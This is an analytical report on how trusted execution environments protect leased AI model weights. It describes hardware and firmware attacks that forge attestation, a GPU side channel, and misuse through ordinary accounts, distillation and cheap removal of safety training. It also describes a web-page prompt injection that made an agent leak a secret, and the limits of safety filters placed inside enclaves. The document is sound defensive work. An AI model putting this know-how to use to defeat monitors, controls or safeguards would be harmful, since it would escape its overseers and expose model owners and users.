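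Suppose a program repeatedly stores "yes" or "no" at one address, where encryption turns "yes" into 81 and "no" into 36. An eavesdropper who sees 81, 81 and 36 can't decrypt anything, but can tell that the first two answers were the same and the third was different. If the eavesdropper also knows that the program always starts with "yes", they can work out that 81 means "yes" and 36 means "no", and read every later answer.

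An older version of Intel SGX, for ordinary PCs, avoided this by changing one input to the encryption at every write. "Yes" might become 81 the first time, 07 the second and 52 the third. But this version could protect only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the limit to 1 terabyte. The higher limit made room for large language models, which do not fit in 512 megabytes, but the new encryption protects them less well.

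The weights are hard to read this way because the cipher works on blocks of 16 bytes, and a block of sixteen 8-bit weights has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for a dictionary of ciphertexts. A signing key is just as hard to guess as a whole, but signing software often uses a few bits of it at a time to pick entries from a small table. An eavesdropper who recognises the ciphertext of each entry can see which entries the software picks, and so learn the key a few bits at a time.

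### Three attacks on the memory connection

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploited this weakness in Intel servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before today's DDR5. Its interposer reads memory traffic without altering it. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reported that the researchers extracted cryptographic keys directly from this traffic. Intel confirms that the keys at risk include those SGX uses for attestation.

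Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory traffic instead of only observing it. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell. If the processor blocks outsiders from address 3 but lets them use address 7, and both lead to the same cell, an outsider can reach the protected data through address 7. According to Intel, the researchers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will.

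The interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The new attack gets around the software fixes that Intel and AMD made after the same team disclosed an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024. The researchers published instructions for building the device, and according to SecurityWeek, they confirmed that no software or firmware update can remove the vulnerability.

Both attacks worked only on DDR4 memory. In the same month, TEE.fail showed that cheap equipment could also be used to attack systems with faster DDR5 memory. The attack, which came from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, targets Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025). Chuang and colleagues kept the cost under $1,000, mostly by buying second-hand. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

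On RAND's scale of attackers, $170,000 is well beyond the budget of a professional opportunist (SL2), while $1,000 is within the budget of an amateur (SL1). The skill required is probably above SL1, although Chuang and colleagues argue that hobbyists could manage it. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The machine's operator normally has both kernel control and access to the motherboard, a combination that an outside thief would find hard to get.

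### A forged report from a fully updated machine

On an Intel server, the quoting enclave signs attestation reports, and a second Intel program certifies the quoting enclave's key using a certification key unique to the machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted this certification key by observing a single signing operation on a server that Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate", meaning it had every available security fix. They could then certify their own signing key and use it on any computer to sign any report they liked.

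A forged report of this kind passes the acceptance rule described earlier. Its certificates lead back to Intel, and Intel has not revoked them because it doesn't know about the theft. The nonce is correct because the attacker signs whatever number the verifier sends. The measurements match because the attacker copies them from the list of approved software. The report also covers a public key, as it should, but the matching private key is on the attacker's ordinary computer. A key-release service that relied on this report would encrypt the model's key for that computer.

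Attackers can extract some secrets even if the attestation keys stay safe. Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from a program inside an SGX enclave on Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its users' data confidential, and used it to obtain the master key that protects the whole network. A TEE uses a similar private key to receive a model's decryption key, so an attacker could steal the model from an approved machine running approved software without forging an attestation report.

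AMD's newest server processors, based on its Zen 5 design, have a feature that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the software that manages the server. AMD added it after attacks in which malicious software compared ciphertexts. The feature doesn't stop an interposer, a device that reads the memory connection directly. Chuang and colleagues used one to extract signing keys from a confidential virtual machine with the feature on.

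### A genuine report from somebody else's GPU

Chuang and colleagues deceived a verifier about the GPU without breaking anything made by NVIDIA. They took a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. The report showed that a real NVIDIA GPU was running in confidential computing mode, but it did not identify the virtual machine using that GPU. They ran two programs without TEE protection, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

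In this arrangement the processor's report has to connect the GPU to the virtual machine, and the researchers could forge that report.

One response, described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), is to put the GPU's report in a signed field of the processor's report, together with details identifying the server. This prevents an operator from attaching an unrelated GPU report to a genuine processor report afterwards. But anyone with a stolen certification key can still sign a forged combined report. The same limit applies to the session-based binding in PAL\*M, because a forged quote can describe a session that never took place.

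Better evidence from the GPU would not by itself protect the weights, because an attacker who uses a forged processor report to get the model's key can decrypt and copy the weights before any GPU is involved.

The GPU package has proved more secure. To read the memory inside it, an attacker would have to open the package and probe its connections, which Gu and colleagues consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. Attackers have little reason to try them while the processor next to the GPU is much easier to break.

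### Breaking AMD's protection with software alone

Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, requires no physical access. AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips connected by a network called Infinity Fabric, which routes memory requests. The motherboard's UEFI firmware sets up part of this routing at startup. SEV-SNP treats that firmware as untrusted, so AMD's security processor, the root of trust, is supposed to catch any dangerous settings.

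*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) shows that some harmful settings go undetected. During start-up, the security processor fills in a table that records who may use each part of memory. Malicious firmware can misroute these entries so that they never reach the table. The table then fails to keep the host (the operator's own software on the server) out of the confidential virtual machine's memory.

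The host can then read and change anything in the virtual machine. It can also forge the attestation report or turn on debugging without the customer noticing. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate. For a model's owner, this attack is worse than an interposer in one respect, because an operator, or a hacker who had taken over the servers' firmware, could carry it out remotely on many servers at once.

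The ETH Zurich team reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on 14 April, identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-54510 and lists fixes for four series of server processors.

| AMD processors | Fix released | Lowest safe firmware value in the attestation report |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, plus a flag for the fix |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
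| EPYC 9005 | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

Server makers deliver the fix as a firmware update. AMD also sells versions of these processors for embedded systems, and it had not yet released the fix for the embedded 9005 series when it published the bulletin. The bulletin's summary refers only to "some Zen 5-based products", but its table also includes the 7003, 8004 and 9004 series, which use older designs. AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and describes only a risk to integrity, although the researchers could both read and change the virtual machine's memory.

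The last column of the table matters most to a model's owner. An operator who wants to use Fabricked will not install the fix voluntarily, but the owner can require it by having the verifier reject any report with a value lower than the one in that column.

The same laboratory soon found a second attack. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde describe how a malicious host can get the security processor to switch off a barrier that keeps devices from accessing protected memory, which the host has no permission to do directly. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds, worked every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, and again let the attacker forge attestation. AMD has assigned it two CVE numbers. Giersfeld and colleagues consider the two attacks the first examples of a class, and recommend changing the design as well as fixing the individual flaws.

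Intel's processors have not been shown to be immune. Schlüter and colleagues looked at Intel first but gave up because the equivalent checks are proprietary and undocumented. They moved to AMD, which had published enough documentation and code to study.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) broke SEV-SNP's integrity protection in another way. The attack depends on simultaneous multithreading, in which one processor core runs two programs at once. A customer can require in advance that the virtual machine run without it, and the attestation report records that choice.

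Requiring a minimum firmware version does not help against a fourth software attack. AMD derives each chip's signing key from a secret seed and the firmware version, so that a chip with old firmware can't sign as if it were up to date. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the seed from EPYC Milan (7003 series) processors using only software. Anyone who has a chip's seed can compute its signing key for any firmware version, including fully patched ones. The seed is in the chip's fuses and an update can't change it, so a verifier can only refuse that chip altogether.

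### Side channels between GPUs

Attackers can also learn about a model from its effects on shared hardware. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a server where two customers rent separate GPUs that exchange data with the same main memory. When one customer's model is busy writing to that memory, the other customer's reads take slightly longer, and the length of the slowdown indicates how long the model's answer is.

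In tests on five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the estimated response lengths had a rank correlation of up to 0.99 with the real ones, but only when the spy could tell where one request ended and the next began. The spy could do this in six of nine runs on the three larger models in the main test. For some models the spy could also tell whether the model had refused a request, because refusals were shorter. The method failed against a standard serving system that writes to main memory in short bursts.

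Song and colleagues do not mention confidential computing mode when they describe their test machines. Their result may not carry over to that mode, because transfers through a bounce buffer produced no signal in their tests, and the mode sends data through bounce buffers on Hopper and most Blackwell systems. This is only an inference, and it wouldn't apply to newer hardware that needs no buffer.

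A second attack crosses the partitions of a single GPU. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) estimated the length of another customer's prompt on NVIDIA's GH200 to within about five tokens on average. NVIDIA told them it did not consider this a security issue because the leak was too coarse. The customers in their experiment were in containers that share one GPU driver, so this result doesn't cover confidential virtual machines either.

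Both attacks reveal information about users but not about the weights. However, the absence of worse results is weak evidence of safety. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, points out that nobody has systematically studied how a language model's distinctive memory use might leak information from inside a TEE. Gu and colleagues note that researchers once reconstructed whole models by watching the traffic between processor, memory and GPU. Encryption on those connections has since made that harder.

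### One stolen key is enough

A broken TEE exposes the user conversations that pass through it while the attacker has access, but repairing or replacing the machine protects later ones. A single false approval permanently exposes the owner's model weights, because the operator of the approved computer can copy the decrypted weights to any machine in any country.

The danger grows with the number of machines that the owner accepts. If each machine has a probability *p* of yielding its key to somebody, and the machines are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* machines does so is

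P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1%, the chance is about 1% for 10 machines, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. A software flaw such as Fabricked makes the situation worse than the formula implies, because it affects every unpatched machine at once.

Many verifiers don't limit *n*. A rule that accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor covers every such processor Intel has sold. An attacker can buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate an approved machine, without getting into a data centre. As noted earlier, OPAQUE's tests for its Weight Custody Manifest cannot detect this impersonation.

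### Who holds the machine

Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against these physical attacks. Intel considers WireTap and Battering RAM outside the scope of its memory encryption, cites a 2021 paper in which it had already set this limit, and does not plan to issue CVEs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends the same position to DDR5 servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

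The boundary makes sense for the situation the vendors had in mind, in which the customer trusts the cloud company to guard the building but does not trust the software that manages its servers. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs are meant for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security. To fit an interposer in a large cloud data centre, a technician would have to get past guards, cameras and colleagues, take a server out of service, and gain control of its kernel. A big cloud company would risk its whole business if customers learned that it had opened their machines.

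None of this applies in a customer's own server room. The customer decides who enters, owns the machine, controls its kernel and firmware, and can work for months without anyone noticing. The attack equipment costs far less than one data-centre GPU. If the model's owner worries mainly about the customer, the vendors' threat model leaves out that main adversary. NVIDIA's reference architecture for customers' premises has the same gap.

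Chuang and colleagues criticise this mismatch in blockchain networks, which anyone can join from anywhere with a machine that passes attestation. One of their examples is BuilderNet, which processes transactions worth millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have extracted its secrets and traded ahead of other users without detection. Leasing a locked model to a distrusted customer is much the same arrangement, except that the secret is more valuable.

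Some people who work on AI safety are pessimistic even about the cloud. They argue that protecting weights from a determined operator is close to impossible, because the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, and a senior executive of a cloud company could order staff to open a server. Others reply that cloud companies already have controls against insiders, and that some hold secret data for the US government. The pessimists answer that this data sits in special facilities, while most commercial AI runs in ordinary data centres. Judging by the published attacks, the pessimists are right about customers who are willing to open their own machines. In a cloud data centre, the outcome depends on whether several people would have to conspire, which nobody can determine from an attestation report.

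### Which defences answer which attacks

Some defences try to establish that a machine is in a guarded place. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the virtual machine's report with evidence from a TPM in the same server, which shows that the server belongs to a trusted data centre. Someone with only a stolen Intel key can't produce the TPM evidence. To stop an attacker from pairing a report from one machine with TPM evidence from another, as in the trick with the borrowed GPU, the design ties both to one physical chassis. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse the machines they control, and Intel says that operators can identify their machines by their platform certificates.

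These methods depend on an organisation that the model's owner trusts to guard the machines. They therefore suit a cloud data centre but do little for a customer's server room, where the organisation guarding the machines would be the one under suspicion. Timed replies don't solve this problem, because they can show that a chip is in the right city, but an interposer works equally well there.

A list of permitted chips is simpler. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users give secrets only to individual processors known to be in secure places. This reduces *n* in the formula above from every processor sold to the few on the list, and it makes a second-hand server useless to an attacker. It doesn't protect against an operator who takes the key from a listed server.

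Revoking a stolen key stops later releases of weights to anyone who uses it, but the chip maker first has to learn of the theft. BREAKFAST's discoverers say it is hard to detect, and an operator who copies a certification key has no reason to disclose it. Revocation also can't recover weights taken before Intel revokes the key, so it is more useful for protecting the owner's next model.

Better memory encryption would address the cause. It needs two properties, which counter different attacks. Integrity checks let the processor detect that somebody has altered or redirected its data. Freshness, meaning that the ciphertext changes at every write, prevents an eavesdropper from recognising repeated values.

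| Attack | What the attacker needs | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Access to the memory slots of a DDR4 server | Fresh ciphertext at every write, which requires new processors; guarded sites |
| Battering RAM | The same access, and a device for under 50 euros | Integrity checks, which some newer Intel processors have; guarded sites |
| TEE.fail | Access to the memory slots of a DDR5 server, and control of its kernel | Fresh ciphertext at every write; guarded sites |
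| Borrowed GPU report | A genuine report from another GPU and, in the demonstrated case, a stolen processor key | Binding the GPU to the virtual machine, if the processor's key is safe |
| Fabricked | Control of the server's firmware and host software | AMD's update, with a minimum version in the verifier's policy |
| BREAKFAST | Control of the host software | Fixes to AMD's firmware and interconnect |
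| StackWarp | A processor with simultaneous multithreading on | Requiring the customer's virtual machine to run without it |
| Extraction of AMD's root seed | Control of the software on an EPYC Milan server | Refusing the chip |

Guards can't stop the last four software attacks, because a hacker can reach a server's firmware over a network. An interposer can still read deterministic ciphertext after a firmware update. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update could change the memory encryption in current processors, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. An owner therefore needs both to guard the hall and to enforce minimum firmware versions.

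Vendors sometimes fix physical weaknesses that their threat models exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD repeats that the attack is outside its threat model, but it released extra protection in December 2025. This was possible because the fix could be delivered as a firmware update.

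Newer chips have only partly fixed these problems. Intel's 5th Generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have an integrity mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Both generations are still on Intel's list of platforms that TEE.fail covers, because integrity checks detect changes to data and a passive interposer doesn't make any. AMD's Zen 5 processors hide ciphertext from malicious software but not from an interposer, and Fabricked and BREAKFAST both worked on them. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems use NVIDIA's own processor instead of an Intel or AMD one. None of these attacks targeted that processor, so its resistance to an operator with an interposer is still unknown.

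## Misuse by permitted users and models outside the system

Even if nobody extracts the chips' secrets, the verifier rejects every altered program, and the key reaches only approved servers in approved countries, people can still misuse the model through an ordinary account or copy its abilities from its answers. They can also steal weights that the owner never encrypted, or download a different model that lacks these controls.

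### Harmful requests from permitted users

Attestation checks a machine and its software, not the purpose of the person sending the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals and spies who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods match those of Russian state hackers, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected its malware, the group used Claude to find and change the detected parts and put the malware back into use, which required neither the model's weights nor a flaw in any server.

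Some attackers gain access by stealing a customer's API key, the password that lets a program use an AI service. Requests sent with a stolen key look like the real customer's. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters hacking collective stole a company's key and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

Filters that check one exchange at a time can also miss misuse, because single requests can look harmless. An app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. The personas talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

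### Privacy that also hides abuse

A provider has to see some of what its customers do to find such cases, and private inference is meant to prevent that. *FuseFSS* (2026) presents a more efficient way to split inference between two servers so that a provider cannot read the prompt. It acknowledges that such methods may make abuse harder to prevent, and suggests checking who may use the model, limiting their requests and auditing answers when the system reveals them.

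Providers differ on how much customer data they need to keep. Some of OpenAI's business customers have "zero data retention", under which the company keeps neither prompts nor answers. Anthropic requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). One reason, according to Anthropic's threat report, is that state-linked biology researchers had abused zero retention, among other methods, to evade the company's controls.

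OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes a compromise called Private Safety Processing. An automated system reviews a customer's related requests together, while the content stays on the customer's own machines or on OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

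An alert's category and severity may be enough to suspend an account, but OpenAI's staff can't tell from them whether the alert was correct. The customer can share the conversation to appeal or to help an investigation. A bank with one rogue employee would probably share it, but a customer who is the abuser has no reason to.

OpenAI began introducing this system in September 2026. In November it started a closed test of Private Inference, which processes prompts in isolated hardware, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). The same report says Anthropic is testing a system that monitors for abuse while companies keep their own data.

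Misuse by permitted users is harder to detect when a locked model runs on the customer's premises. The model's owner can't see the prompts, and learns how many there were only if the approved program reports the count.

### Filters inside the protected environment

One proposed reply is to put the safety filter in the same approved program as the model. An operator who removed the filter would change the program's measurement and lose access to the key. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, develops this idea in a study for a fellowship at MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. In outline, it works like this:

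1. Before the model sees a prompt, a classifier (a program trained to recognise dangerous requests) checks it.
2. If the classifier flags the prompt, a second private system decides what to do, so no employee has to read it.
3. The program checks that the user has permission, for example through a proof of age that doesn't reveal the user's name.
4. It adds a summary of the work to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

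An auditor then checks the program's attestation just as a customer would, and reads its source code to see what the filter does.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) adds evidence for each answer. Its program combines a public filter with a developer's secret AI agent. For a prompt *x* and an answer *r*, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with a hash of both:

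*d* = H(*x*, *r*)

Anyone with the prompt, the answer and the filter's code can confirm that this answer came through this filter, without seeing the agent.

The filter's alerts create a privacy risk, because an alert that leaves the TEE could contain more than the user expects. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called CORDE. Before any of a user's data leaves the TEE, the program has to record exactly what is being sent, to whom and why, in a log that the user can read. The log runs in a second TEE. A dishonest provider might show users a different log with fewer entries, so the program gives each user the public key of the log it writes to, and the user checks the entries' signatures against that key.

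On a server with an NVIDIA H100, recording each disclosure with CORDE slowed an agent's tasks by only 0.44%. In one demonstration, hidden instructions on a web page tricked the agent into sending out a secret while it looked up a café's opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but its log recorded what was sent and where. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider won't hide information in the wording of an innocent-looking alert, because the log would preserve the alert as evidence. That assumption is more plausible for a company that needs to protect its reputation than for an intelligence service.

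Gloria Z found much of this workable. Companies already build attested inference services for customers who want privacy, so auditors could reuse the same checks. Auditors would examine how the software handles data without needing the data itself, so safety checks would not require mass surveillance.

The study first considers software flaws. A measurement may omit a setting that turns the filter off, a kind of gap the WhatsApp audit also found, and the filter may contain bugs. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) states, attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", so a filter can pass attestation even if it misses half of all dangerous requests.

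Gloria Z is most concerned that outsiders cannot inspect the hardware. Anyone who controls a chip maker's certification keys could produce valid reports for any software, and a government might pressure a company in its territory to do so.

An operator could also start a second confidential virtual machine with no filter, and the first one's report would not reveal it. To show how much computation this could hide, the study gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Together, 1% of them perform 10¹⁷ a second, so they would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ calculations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

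Conditional key release removes part of this doubt for a locked model, because the second virtual machine would not receive the key. That machine could still run any model that needs no key.

### Who decides what the filter blocks

In a system with conditional key release, whoever approves the program's measurement also approves its filter. The model's owner normally does this, although a government could require a particular filter by law. Shiina and colleagues likewise leave the service's policy to the provider.

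Users may fear that a filter for biological weapons will later be extended to block political criticism. If the filter's rules are part of the measured code, any change to them produces a new measurement, and an auditor can compare the two versions. If the program instead loads a list of banned topics after the measurement, that list could change without producing a new one.

Publishing the rules makes abuse of the filter easier to detect, but it also lets attackers practise on their own copy until a harmful request gets through. Showing the rules only to chosen auditors would reduce both risks, though users would then have to trust the auditors. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such systems.

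### Copying a model through its answers

A user can also copy much of what a model does without reading its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers often use this method to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it without permission to gain many of a model's abilities for much less than the original cost.

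Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this, as noted earlier. The copy has different weights, so it needs no key and runs anywhere.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report describes much larger campaigns.

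| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, making Claude write out its reasoning before answering. According to Anthropic, Alibaba then used these transcripts to train three versions of its Qwen models.

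Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the accusation. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) noted that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. China has rejected claims of this kind, but the US government supports the general charge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

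The approved program could limit how many requests each account sends, but an attacker can open more accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. With a daily limit of 100 requests per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to send as many. Anthropic had already found one network of resellers running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

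Watching for patterns across accounts works better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. These methods block suspicious requests, restrict repeat offenders and make Claude's detailed reasoning harder to extract. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the safety system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. A 90% cut to a campaign of Alibaba's size would still leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three companies in the February case collected in total.

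These defences conflict with both private inference and delivery to a customer's own server. Distillation is detectable because similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A filter inside one customer's TEE can check only that customer's prompts, and the model's owner may see nothing.

Distillers can also avoid the provider by buying other people's conversations with its models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that this is hard to stop because the conversations came from legitimate accounts.

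Attestation would have helped with one part of these campaigns. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Customers could have noticed the substitution if they had demanded proof of which model answered, as in PAL\*M.

A distilled copy usually lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic says Zhipu took hacking abilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a US assessment found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks up to that point.

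### Copies that the owner never encrypted

The key-release service controls only the encrypted file that the owner sends out. Encrypting that file does not affect the readable copies the owner already has.

During training, a model's weights are held in the training cluster's memory, and developers regularly save them to disk as checkpoints so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. A 90-day training run that saved a checkpoint every six hours would produce 360 of them, and the last few would be almost as capable as the finished model. Engineers then make further copies to fine-tune the model, test it or store its weights at lower precision, and the company may keep backups of these files. An employee or intruder who can read any of them can copy the weights without attacking a TEE.

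An owner can encrypt the checkpoints and backups and limit which staff can decrypt them. But in ordinary training, an administrator of the cluster can read the weights from memory. Confidential training would prevent this by creating the weights inside TEEs and encrypting every checkpoint before it leaves them. Engineers could then work on the model only through approved programs, so even the owner's staff would never have a readable copy of the weights.

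Confidential training would slow training by 10 to 32%, based on the tests described earlier, and make errors harder to trace. The staff who approve programs would remain a risk, because they could approve one that exports the weights. Finally, confidential training protects only models trained that way from the start. Encrypting an older model now doesn't affect copies of its checkpoints that somebody has already made.

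### Models that nobody locked

A person refused access to a locked model can download another one. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware, and GLM-5.3 is one example. The same article reports that DeepSeek's models in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026 were nearly as capable as the best from Anthropic and OpenAI and cost far less. Locking a closed model therefore keeps a given level of ability from the public only for a limited time, even if nobody breaks the lock.

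Once the weights are public, the developer can't filter prompts or close accounts. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests stays in the weights, but users can remove it cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo a model's safety training.

For a more durable safeguard, a developer can try removing dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, from the training data. Any copy of the model then lacks that knowledge too, and an attacker who wants to restore it has to find suitable material and train the model on it. But a model that is good at programming in general can probably work out much of what was removed.

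### Moving the rules into chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models could make people less safe. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions with GPUs. Many other countries can either run a downloaded model or send their data abroad. Gomes expects that if governments restricted downloads without offering an alternative, people would turn to unofficial copies and to providers with less oversight. Keeping model weights secret also wouldn't stop people from removing safeguards, because the $0.20 attack worked on a closed model whose owner sold fine-tuning.

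Weights are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects from a few manufacturers. Gomes therefore proposes leaving the weights open and putting the rules into hardware. The means include TEEs and FlexHEG, a proposed design that adds a security processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to AI chips. There would be three rules at first:

- Chips produce a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
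- The most capable models run only in attested installations, which prevents unauthorised duplicates.
- Chips report regularly that they comply, and lose some of their capability if they miss a report.

Today's chips enforce none of this. An H100 can sign an attestation report on request, but it will run any model whether or not its owner requests one. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H100s.

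Gomes accepts that older chips will remain outside the system for years, and compares this to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The comparison works for total computing power. If the world's computing power doubled every year and all new chips enforced the rules, older chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. A developer who needed a large share of that total to train a model would find it hard to avoid the rules. But there would still be as many older chips as before, and a criminal group would need only one server containing them to run a model.

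The second rule also conflicts with openness. Nothing in a readable file of weights prevents an old chip from running the model, so the rule could be enforced only on models that developers deliver encrypted. Those models would be locked, which raises disputes over who holds the key. Gomes would address these disputes by requiring several parties to authorise any restriction.

Two of Gomes's own observations weaken the proposal further. Small open-weight models run on ordinary computers, which the rules for AI chips would not cover. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing power that it falls outside European rules based on the size of a training run, and a chip that records only large training runs would not record it either. Gomes also lists TEEs as a hardware defence against distillation, but they protect only the weights, so a competitor can still learn from the model's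 answers.

Gomes replies to such objections that door locks are worth having even though they don't stop every burglar. That is a good argument for rules on large training runs and large services, where evasion would become expensive, but a weak one when a model already runs on a server without these controls.

| Misuse | Control that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A permitted user makes a harmful request | Safety training, and a filter in the approved program |
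| A user spreads harm over many innocent-looking requests | Review of related requests, which needs stored content or an automated system that can read it |
| An attacker uses a stolen account | Identity checks and monitoring of account behaviour |
| A competitor trains a model on the answers | Detection across accounts, request limits and hidden reasoning |
| A competitor buys other users' conversations | Almost none, apart from contracts with resellers |
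| An insider copies a checkpoint or backup | Encrypted storage, limits on staff access and confidential training |
| An operator runs another model beside the approved one | Accounting for all the computing power on the site, still largely unsolved |
| Someone removes an open-weight model's safeguards | Removing dangerous material before training, which helps only partly |
| Someone runs an open-weight model on an existing chip | None |
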